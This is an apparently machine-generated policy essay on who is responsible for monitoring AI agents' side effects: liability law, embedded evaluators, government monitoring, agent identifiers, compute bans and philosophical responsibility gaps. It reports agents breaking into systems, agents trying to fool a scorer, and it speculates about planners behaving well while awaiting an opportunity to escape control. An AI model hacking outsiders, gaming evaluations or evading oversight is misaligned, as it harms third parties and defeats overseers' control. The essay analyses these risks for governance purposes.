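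A large developer can't solve a shared problem alone either. Suppose its model runs half of the 10,000 ordering agents in week 25, and the developer cuts their orders to 100 parts each. The other agents still order 210 each, so the suppliers can fill only 66% of the total of about 1,552,500 parts. Each of that developer's customers then receives 66 of the 100 parts they need, and will probably look for another developer.

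### How the law is moving

Current law covers developers' responsibility for harm that has already happened more than any duty to watch for it. California's AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI's autonomy but doesn't specify who should pay, and a developer can still argue that the deployer gave the agent too much access.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows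 that a defect is likely. Hilbert recommends a similar presumption for American courts, because outsiders can rarely show which design choice in a huge model caused a particular output.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that agents might do. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it after the July attack. Someone who only lost phone service for an evening couldn't use it either. If the father fell while his alarm was dead, his injuries would count, but he would have to convince a court that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In most cases a developer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be most useful against claims about the least expected side effects.

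American courts are working out the same questions case by case. A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following conversations with its chatbot. According to Hilbert, the court treated the whole chatbot as a product, and Google remained a defendant because it allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. That reasoning could apply to the developer of a model that another company turns into an agent.

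DT Next's *Product liability* mentions a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University. She claims that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, so her case is about misuse and may have little bearing on side effects. The State of Florida and LASST, a non-profit legal group, have also sued the company. A suit by a state can matter for side effects that harm many people slightly, because a state can often sue on behalf of all its residents when no single victim would find it worth hiring a lawyer.

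Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy are sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose liability for hacking by AI agents, and Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) wrote in December that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

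Some writers want *strict liability*, which makes a company pay even if it couldn't have known of the danger. DT Next's editorial compares AI to a tiger, whose owner is liable for a bite however carefully he guarded it. The law professor Danielle Citron argues in *Responsabilidad objetiva para los ejecutivos del sector de la IA* that such a rule might make AI companies slow down until they know how to operate safely. Strict liability would avoid disputes over which harms a developer could have foreseen, but a court would still have to trace the harm to that developer's agents.

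### Companies that investigate themselves

A developer that finds a fault in its agents has found evidence that victims could use against it. It also risks losing customers and attracting regulators. The more liable developers are for harm, the stronger their reason to look less closely or understate what they find.

The 2026 record on this is mixed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic that it saw no sign the company's own systems would ever have caught the three break-ins. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" about misalignment this severe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming faults it didn't have to disclose, but allows that it may have left out the worst, and outsiders have no way to check.

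*Embedded evaluators* are meant to solve this problem. They come from an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with access to its models, logs and staff before the company has written its own account. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

The best-documented examples of outside access are still temporary reviews, and they began before the promises. One is METR and Redwood Research's six-day review at OpenAI. In its August post, Anthropic said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. These reviews start after somebody has noticed a harm, whereas an embedded evaluator could read the alerts that staff dismissed and ask why they dismissed them.

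To judge whether the companies have kept their promises, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, which logs the evaluators can open without asking permission, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also send them away. Evaluators who depend on its goodwill may soften their reports, as Wijk and colleagues admitted they had considered doing.

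Evaluators inside one company also see only that company's agents. An organisation with staff at several developers could compare the developers' logs and might notice a shortage building up across all of them, but only if the companies let it share what it saw.

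## The case for making public authorities responsible

A public authority can demand what an embedded evaluator has to ask for. It can order every developer to supply the same figures, compare them, and tell all of them to stop at once. This would end the parts shortage without hurting whoever acted first. When one large developer cut its agents' orders to 100, its customers received only 66 parts each. If a government capped every firm's order at 100, whichever model placed it, total orders would fall to 1,000,000 and the suppliers could fill them all. (Rival companies that agreed on such a cap among themselves might be breaking competition law.)

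Governments also act for people whom no contract protects. A woman who loses her phone service because 300,000 strangers' agents changed tariffs isn't a customer of the companies that built or ran those agents. She can't read the agents' logs or take her business elsewhere. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) adds that governments can make reporting compulsory and can act on what they learn. One precedent it gives is the US Food and Drug Administration, which links individual doctors' observations to population-wide data and can then add a warning to a drug or take it off the market.

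Some harms show up only when data from many organisations is combined. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that tells an agent to keep finding the best long-term employees. The agent reads applications, interviews candidates, hires people and later analyses their performance. If the agent is biased, the company may never notice, and the worst effects may be visible only to someone who compares hiring across many companies.

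Proposals for government action differ mainly in how early governments would step in. The most drastic would stop developers from building certain agents.

### Forbidding the most capable planners

Bengio and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable long-term planner, so they want governments to act before one exists. Governments would prohibit developers from building such planners and tightly control the resources needed to build them. The two main mechanisms are mandatory reporting and production controls.

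A law of this kind has to define which planners are too capable. Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy Podcast how officials could do this. They would list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce those abilities. Developers could build what they liked below that level of computing power. Above it, the law would forbid agents designed to be as good as possible at achieving long-term goals but allow systems that purely imitate people.

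Cohen didn't commit to a limit, but said it might be 10 to the power of 20-something or 30-something arithmetic operations. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so a limit of 10³⁰ would allow training runs about 25,000 times as large.

A system would count as "dangerously capable" if it was trained with enough resources that it might have the listed abilities, even if nobody had seen it use them. Cohen accepts that this would also stop some harmless systems. He isn't optimistic that researchers can identify the dangerous ones very precisely, and he thinks it would be too risky for governments to wait until they can. Governments could relax the rules once somebody knew how to verify that an advanced planner was safe.

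Unlike monitoring, a ban doesn't depend on anybody noticing a side effect in time. Governments also have to impose it, because a company that held back voluntarily would lose business to one that didn't. In the abstract of a later talk, Cohen lists several ways to make such agents safer, including having them imitate humans or optimize only for the near future. All of them seem to make the agents less capable, so he expects a race to the bottom unless countries coordinate.

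Osogami agrees that nobody should build these planners but doubts that training compute can identify them. An agent can gain much of its reasoning ability after training, by thinking for longer or searching through more plans, and a new technique may produce the same ability with far less training. A ban based on training compute could therefore miss a smaller model that is dangerous when run for a week.

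A ban has also become more difficult since 2024, as developers have used reinforcement learning to train agents for longer and longer tasks. If this continues, the law will have to separate permitted from prohibited agents among the industry's main products, and a ban will be far more disruptive than one on an unusual design that few companies want. Whether that disruption is justified depends on how convincing one finds the case that a single planner could cause a catastrophe. A ban would not address the risk from ten thousand ordinary agents placing orders.

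### Limiting how far an agent may act alone

Osogami's own proposal, which is milder, would limit how many actions an agent may take before it has to consult a person. If experience shows that all sequences of, say, 99 actions carry a very low risk, regulators could allow 100, and later 101. They would count only actions that affect the outside world, such as a payment or a message, and not the agent's private reasoning. A developer or deployer would send the regulator a list of the actions its agent can take, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

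The rule is easier to apply than one based on effects, because an agent can count its own actions but nobody can observe everything those actions change. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. But a very capable agent might behave well while waiting for a better opportunity, so a good record with action sequences of one length is weaker evidence about the next length than it appears. The person the agent consults may also approve its requests without reading them.

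Groups of agents are harder still to limit. The 17,600 actions in the July attack averaged only about 25 per agent, so a limit of 100 outside actions per agent might not have stopped it. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, which could have worked in July if OpenAI had known that the agents were cooperating. He says he has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance, like those of the ordering agents, which each need only one action a week.

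*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring an AI system's agency instead of its actions. It divides agency into three qualities: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. For each quality, researchers would train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the quality from the model's internal numbers as the model runs. They would change the quality by slightly adjusting those numbers. Regulators could then require tests before release, set stricter limits on agency for sensitive uses such as power grids, and forbid any agent above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

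Persistence is a sensible thing to measure, since OpenAI had trained most of July's attackers to be persistent. It might also be harder for a model to cheat a measurement of its internals than a test of its behaviour. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the controls they propose work, and anyone who downloads an open model could undo them. Developers also sell persistence as a feature, and a regulator that set a low limit on it would make agents less useful for long tasks.

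### How an authority could see agents from every developer

Monitoring agents from different developers would start with a way to recognise them. Chan and colleagues propose *agent identifiers*, labels that an agent attaches to what it sends, such as an extra line in a request to a website. The simplest label shows only that the sender is an AI agent. A fuller one could link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the developer, the user, the tools the agent can use and its goal.

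Suppose the 300,000 agents that rush to one phone tariff come from six developers, 50,000 from each. If each developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, each developer sees the rush as only half a percent of its daily traffic and could easily overlook it. But the phone transfer system receives all 300,000 requests. If agents carried identifiers, the system's operators would see within minutes that agents were sending nearly all of the requests, and would know which six companies to call. They could also give each agent a later date to try again.

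In cases like this, the receiving organisation can do much of the monitoring itself. In the syringe example nobody can, because the request passes through three companies' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every agent a permanent identifier, so that investigators can tell two copies of the same model apart. It also recommends logging the whole chain, including each handover, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logs.

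An authority could prevent such a shortage only by combining information from several companies in time. American financial regulators already do something similar with human traders. Chan and colleagues point out that the CFTC collects identifying information about anyone who trades above a certain volume, so it can add up that person's trades across accounts and brokers. After the Flash Crash, the SEC went further with its audit trail of all orders. A health authority could follow the CFTC's approach and require identifiers only on large orders for important medicines.

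Identifiers would also help victims. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence about a harmful agent is split. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose it is, while the company hosting the model has the customer's account in a log but doesn't know which of its many sessions to check. Hugging Face had no standard way to trace its attackers to OpenAI and ask the company to stop them. Investigators can still make the connection case by case, as they do with human hackers, but this takes time, and there may soon be far more cases.

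Identifiers work only if agents carry them. An honest developer would include them, but someone running an open model on their own computers could leave them out. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could watch for very large groups of agents without identifiers, since running so many takes a lot of hardware.

### Incident reports, usage data and sector regulators

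Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of them. All four rely on news and other public reports, and none requires a full description of how an agent caused the harm, as the paper's own registry does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident should contain. The experts suggested including details such as which tools the agent used, what it had stored in its memory and how much autonomy it had. They also warned that the reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

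Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found no dedicated, secure system for companies to report these incidents in full, and noted that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from recording them.

Incident reports also miss changes that nobody experiences as an incident. To detect these, Stein and colleagues want governments to collect figures on ordinary use of AI. Companies that host models could report how much each industry and region uses them, and application makers could report what people use their products for and which tools the AI can operate. If most hospitals turned out to order medicines through agents that run on the same model, regulators could ask for a backup before anything went wrong. The UK's statistics office already receives combined figures from payment companies and can legally compel businesses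 to answer its surveys.

Monthly figures would arrive too late for a rush that lasts one evening. They seem better suited to the slow loss of human roles that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A government that knew each year how much purchasing, management and official work had passed to AI agents would at least know how quickly the change was happening.

Sector regulators could instead monitor the supplies and systems that might run out or break down. A medicines agency that tracks stocks will notice a shortage whether the cause is an open model, a closed one or a factory fire. It may not know when AI agents are the cause, and without identifiers or logs it may apply the wrong remedy. Chan and colleagues add that one agent may do work that different agencies regulate, such as financial and legal services, so the agencies would have to share their observations.

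| Method | What an authority could learn | What existed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Whose agent sent a request | Research proposals and voluntary standards |
| Activity logs | What an agent did, step by step | Logs that companies keep separately |
| Incident reports | Harms that somebody has noticed | Public databases, and legal duties for some large developers |
| Usage data | How much an industry relies on agents | Mainly surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's |
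| Sector regulators | Shortages, outages and sudden price changes | Regulators for health, energy, finance and telecoms |

Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* argues that governments need this kind of visibility before they can decide on consistent liability rules for agents. Most of that visibility would require new laws, because the companies have little reason to reveal their customers' business to each other.

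### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The main laws on advanced AI apply to the few companies that train the largest models, as measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Developers covered | Time to report a serious incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Normally those above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
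| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

The European duties have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

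The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have acted first: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law is similar and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

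Reporting deadlines help only after somebody has noticed an incident. OpenAI took nine days to discover July's attack and announced it a day later, so a 72-hour limit would have made little difference.

The definitions also exclude a great deal. A "critical safety incident" in California generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in July, but another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents that tried to fool a scorer meet that description. A shortage that built up over 25 weeks, with small losses at 10,000 firms, would probably not count as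 a single incident.

Europe comes closer to a duty to look for effects that nobody has reported yet. Developers must assess risks that could arise from the use of their models, and the voluntary code includes loss of control among those risks. The Commission's AI Office must monitor unforeseen risks from general-purpose models, with help from a panel of independent scientists who can raise an alert. At least one public authority is therefore formally responsible for watching. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, which fits a single dangerous planner much better than many cheap purchasing agents. Each developer assesses its own model, and the law doesn't require it to send the AI Office regular figures on what its customers' agents are doing.

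The European rules also apply to models that developers put on the market, so they may not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of July's attack. California's internal-use summaries would be more likely to cover such a model. *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* calls for broader oversight than any of these laws provides, with regulators monitoring model development and supercomputer use.

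### Britain's plans for essential services

In a speech on 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced plans to extend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, to cover incidents involving AI agents in essential services. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks*, the bill covers healthcare, transport, energy and water, and many of the companies that run their computers. Ministers could order an organisation to isolate a high-risk system when a cyber threat endangers national security.

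Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government plans to amend the bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Reporting near misses matters because OpenAI had several before July that nobody outside the company knew about.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The reporting duty was only under consideration, and it might apply only to operators of essential services, which are the likely victims.

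Reports from victims could still be useful. A hospital can notice a shortage or a break-in no matter which developer's agents caused it, so collecting reports from every hospital would give a regulator a form of cross-developer monitoring. But victims don't always notice, as Anthropic's three break-ins showed, so the regulator would need reports from developers too.

### Too few people and too little time

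Regulators may be unable to keep up with AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The American government's main body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already struggles to keep up with reports of software flaws. Chocron and colleagues write that it processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The backlog still grew, and the agency now has to choose which flaws to analyse first.

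More staff would help with investigations, but no number of officials could read every agent's log. Officials could instead require automatic limits in advance, like the one that paused trading during the Flash Crash. A telecoms regulator could require the phone transfer system to queue requests once they exceed ten times the usual number. Officials could spend months setting the limit, and it would still take effect in seconds. Such limits work best where all the activity passes through one system.

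Governments can also become faster. Narayan said that a British service for monitoring vulnerabilities had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Eight days is still longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

### Governments that decline the task

A government may also not want the responsibility. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump described it as "morally binding". As with embedded evaluators, a company that disliked the auditor's findings could legally end the arrangement.

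TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* attributes the Trump administration's reluctance to its belief that slowing down would hand China the lead in AI. The article also reports that in September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Britain's AI Security Institute has since regained access after negotiations with the White House, but its testing still depends on companies and a foreign government that could withdraw their cooperation.

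Britain has hesitated too. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI but had not yet done so. They propose a flexible regulator that would enforce broad principles. ITPro reported that Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that he would consider compulsory testing if needed. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026).

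Industry opposition is part of the reason. When California considered SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic harm, Cohen argued that its opponents contradicted themselves by calling the risk speculative, since a company stood to lose much under the bill only if its models might really cause such harm. The point is fair for liability, but a company can also object to paperwork, legal fees and the chance of a mistaken lawsuit. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed the less demanding SB 53 a year later.

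None of this shows that governments aren't responsible for watching, since a city that closes its fire station is still responsible for running one. But it does mean that developers and deployers can't reduce their own monitoring on the assumption that a public authority will take over.

### The power to watch everybody

A government that could track every agent would know a great deal about every citizen. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents do more of what people used to do themselves, information about an agent becomes nearly the same as information about its user. Agents may also be easier to track than people, since a few companies handle most of their activity. A government could use records of agents' activity to find out who had booked a train to a protest, and if it had the power to halt dangerous agents, it could use that power to halt an opposition party's agents.

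Giving a public authority permanent access to every AI agent's log would itself be an existential-scale risk, because it would make it easier to build a state that sees everything its citizens do and that nobody can remove. Such a state could well be the unrecoverable dystopia Ord describes.

Chan and colleagues would give each authority only the information its task requires. Most tasks would need only totals, some would need individual records without names, and few would need names. When an authority asked for names, an independent adjudicator could decide whether its reason was good enough. A medicines agency could watch for shortages using totals from each hospital, and a user would have to be identified only to investigate a particular harm. These limits would be weakest in the countries where the danger is greatest, because they depend on the government respecting its own courts.

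Businesses also have concerns. Stein and colleagues note that figures on where people use AI could reveal gaps in the market to competitors, and that detailed incident reports could teach criminals new methods. But they also cite evidence that complete confidentiality can leave regulators facing a conflict between public safety and commercial interests.

### Effects that cross borders

AI agents can cause harm in countries whose governments have no authority over the agents' developers. TechRadar reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June 2026, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Australia can investigate what happened on its own computers, but the logs needed to explain it are in the United States. A national ban on the most capable AI planners would be limited in the same way, because a developer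 in another country could still build one.

Cohen suggests that a government could deal with this by restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or by signing treaties under which each side adopts similar limits and lets the other verify them. Verification is still a young field. Narayan hopes Britain can build expertise in it, partly through its experience in designing computer chips.

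The United States and China have taken a smaller step. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, Axios reported. The channel could prevent the crisis Schneier imagined, in which one country mistakes the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, because an official could call and say whose agents they were.

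But the official would have to know, and for nine days in July even OpenAI didn't. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington about it during that time, nobody in the American government would have known what had happened.

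## Whether blame and damages can work for an existential harm

Most of the duties proposed for users, developers and governments depend on the threat of blame, fines or lawsuits. A company watches its agents partly because it can expect these if it neglects to and the agents hurt somebody. The threat is weaker for an existential harm. Perhaps nobody intended or foresaw the harm, so nobody deserves the blame. Even if somebody does deserve it, no company could pay for the damage, and there may be no court left to order payment.

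### Control and knowledge

People usually blame somebody for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might result. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how we apply these two conditions to ordinary machines. The manual sets out what a machine will do, so whoever runs it as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. We blame the person who lit a candle if it burns down a house, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

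A machine that learns is harder to fit into this scheme. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory, so nobody could have predicted this delay. Such a lift also learns by trial and error, so mistakes are normal. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anybody, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines.

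Most of today's planning agents run on models that stop learning when their training ends, but the argument still applies to them fairly well. Their developers have to infer a model's future behaviour from tests because they can't read it from the model's internal numbers. An agent's behaviour also depends on the websites, files and messages it comes across. In the phone contract example, the user didn't expect the agent to disable an alarm, and the developer had never heard of the alarm.

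In a footnote, Matthias considers a hypothetical manufacturer that knows 97% of its lifts run very close to their best performance. He says this doesn't settle the question of responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But knowing that three lifts in a hundred will perform worse is relevant to blame, and much of the later disagreement is about whether such knowledge is enough to justify it.

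### Many hands

Responsibility can also be unclear when no learning machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied this to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 to six patients, several of whom died. The software contained errors, the designers had left out safety locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Nissenbaum worried that people would stop looking for whoever was accountable, especially if they could blame a "bug" or the computer.

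Philosophers disagree about whether the blame individuals bear can fall short of what a disaster seems to demand. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody had checked them, and the captain had no warning light. According to the overview article *Responsibility Gaps*, Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that the blame we can fairly assign to individuals may add up to less than the disaster seems to call for. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that any responsibility is missing. It argues that several people were at fault and that the only difficulty is finding out how much each of them was.

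That answer works for the ferry because people on board and in the company had neglected their duties, but it doesn't work for the parts shortage, in which 10,000 firms each ordered a few spare parts. None of the purchasing managers was careless, so a more thorough investigation would find very little blame to share out.

Pettit also gives an example in which a group does something that every member opposes. A three-person committee must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. It will do so only if a majority agrees on each of three points: that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the staff can bear the cut. Each member rejects a different point, so all three oppose the cut. But each point passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead. A group of agents that voted separately on the parts of a plan could likewise adopt a plan that each of them would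 have rejected as a whole.

Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent with a credit card can also hire people through online labour platforms to do physical jobs. These workers may not know what they are contributing to, and if they don't, criminal law generally doesn't punish them.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four problems. The planning-agent examples in this table are invented.

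| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Ten thousand firms cause a shortage by ordering spare parts |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why an agent changed her treatment |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A ministry doesn't know why a contractor's agent refused a benefit |
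| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | An engineer assumes that harm to outsiders is somebody else's job |

Active responsibility is the closest of these to a responsibility to watch, because it concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways it can fail. A manager may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its bad effects aren't hers to prevent. Other people know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or give in to pressure from their superiors. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a security alert and let the test continue. They may have had a duty they weren't equipped to carry out, though this isn't clear from OpenAI's account.

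*Responsibility Gaps* argues against treating the four problems as one, because solving one may leave another unsolved. If a company explains exactly how its agent caused a death, the family may still find nobody to blame. This separation helps with existential harm, because an organisation can make watching for it part of somebody's job, train them and let them stop a run, even if philosophers never agree on who would be to blame for a catastrophe.

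### The case that there is no gap

Suppose a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* still holds him responsible, because he knew this could happen and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, anyone who releases or uses a system they know to be unpredictable is responsible for that choice, even if they didn't foresee the particular accident. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, knows that it might hit a cyclist, even without knowing when or where.

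Peter Königs makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). A manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is clearly blameworthy, however autonomous the machine was. He allows that a gap may remain when everybody took proper care, but thinks we needn't be too concerned about it. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new machines. For example, somebody who doesn't deserve punishment may still owe the victims an explanation. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that some harms are blameless. They argue that in other cases the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real question is whether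 the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. He argues that even a company with the best intentions would have no say in the machine's decisions after release. But Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and today's planning agents don't have it. Developers can still influence how a model behaves. Anthropic, for example, made a model much more willing to attack outsiders just by changing its training. Champagne's advice is also close to what the deniers want, since he would put pressure on companies before release and have them publicly accept the consequences in advance.

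For a single very capable planner, the deniers have the better argument. Researchers have published warnings about such systems for decades, so a developer that released one couldn't claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. The developer also had the control that matters, because it could have decided not to release the system.

The deniers' argument is weaker when the harm comes from many ordinary agents. Suppose all 10,000 firms have read about the parts shortage and know what their orders add up to. They have the knowledge that blame requires, but no single firm controls the total. A firm that cuts its own order will run short of parts, and the shortage will continue. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also concedes that a gap may exist where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The first large systemic effect of a new kind might well be such a case.

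Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, where every option harms somebody, leaving the decision to a machine can spare a person the guilt. This is attractive when the choice is unavoidable, but a task such as ordering machine parts doesn't require people to put humanity at risk.

### A duty that doesn't depend on blame

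Blame expresses the victims' anger, reinforces shared rules, helps victims obtain compensation and makes other people more careful. After human extinction, it could do none of this because nobody would be left. Fear of blame could still influence people beforehand, but only if they took the catastrophe seriously enough to imagine being blamed for it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that prevention doesn't always need punishment, because a programmer can correct a system after its first mistake. This makes sense for an algorithm that rejects every job application from a woman, but not for a mistake that leaves no opportunity to correct it.

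In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas described a kind of responsibility that exists before any harm occurs. His model is a parent's duty to look after a newborn, which exists because the child is vulnerable and the parent has power over its survival. The duty doesn't depend on the parent having done anything wrong, or on the child being able to complain. Jonas thought that modern technology had given people a similar power over future generations, who can't complain either. He concluded that we have a duty to investigate the distant effects of what we do, and that when humanity's existence is at stake, we should give more weight to a prediction of disaster than to a prediction of success.

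This supports a responsibility to watch that grows with a party's power. A developer that can change millions of agents at once has much more of this responsibility than a user with one phone contract. But Jonas's rule about predictions is hard to apply when every option comes with a frightening prediction. Unrestricted agents might escape human control, while a government with the power to watch all of them might become impossible to remove. Jonas's reasoning led him to consider whether a well-meaning tyranny would be better than a democracy at imposing the necessary sacrifices.

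The German sociologist Ulrich Beck explained why institutions with many rules can still leave nobody responsible. He called this *organised irresponsibility*, a phrase from the subtitle of his 1988 book *Gegengifte* (in English, *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*). One of his examples is a glass factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Lead and arsenic dust fell on the town, and residents got rashes and headaches. The dust visibly came from the factory's chimneys, but other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, and the case ended with a modest payment. When a rule requires proof against an individual polluter, each polluter is better protected the more of them there are. The same rule would protect the 10,000 firms, even if none of them sought that protection.

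Beck wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that those who create a hazard have to show that it is safe. For planning agents, this would mean requiring a developer or large deployer to show that it is looking for side effects, and penalising it if it isn't. Fire inspectors can similarly fine a theatre for locking its emergency exits before there is a fire or a victim, and without deciding who would be to blame if the theatre burned down.

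A responsibility to watch can therefore work without blame for the catastrophe, but it probably still needs a penalty for failing to watch, which someone must impose before a catastrophe happens. This is easier when the duty is specific, such as answering a severe alert within 30 minutes, because an inspector couldn't check compliance with a general duty to prevent unforeseen harm to humanity.

### When the threat of damages works

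The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making people careful in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a firm decides for itself how careful to be and pays for the harm it causes, while under regulation, an authority decides in advance what the firm must do. His comparison depends on four factors.

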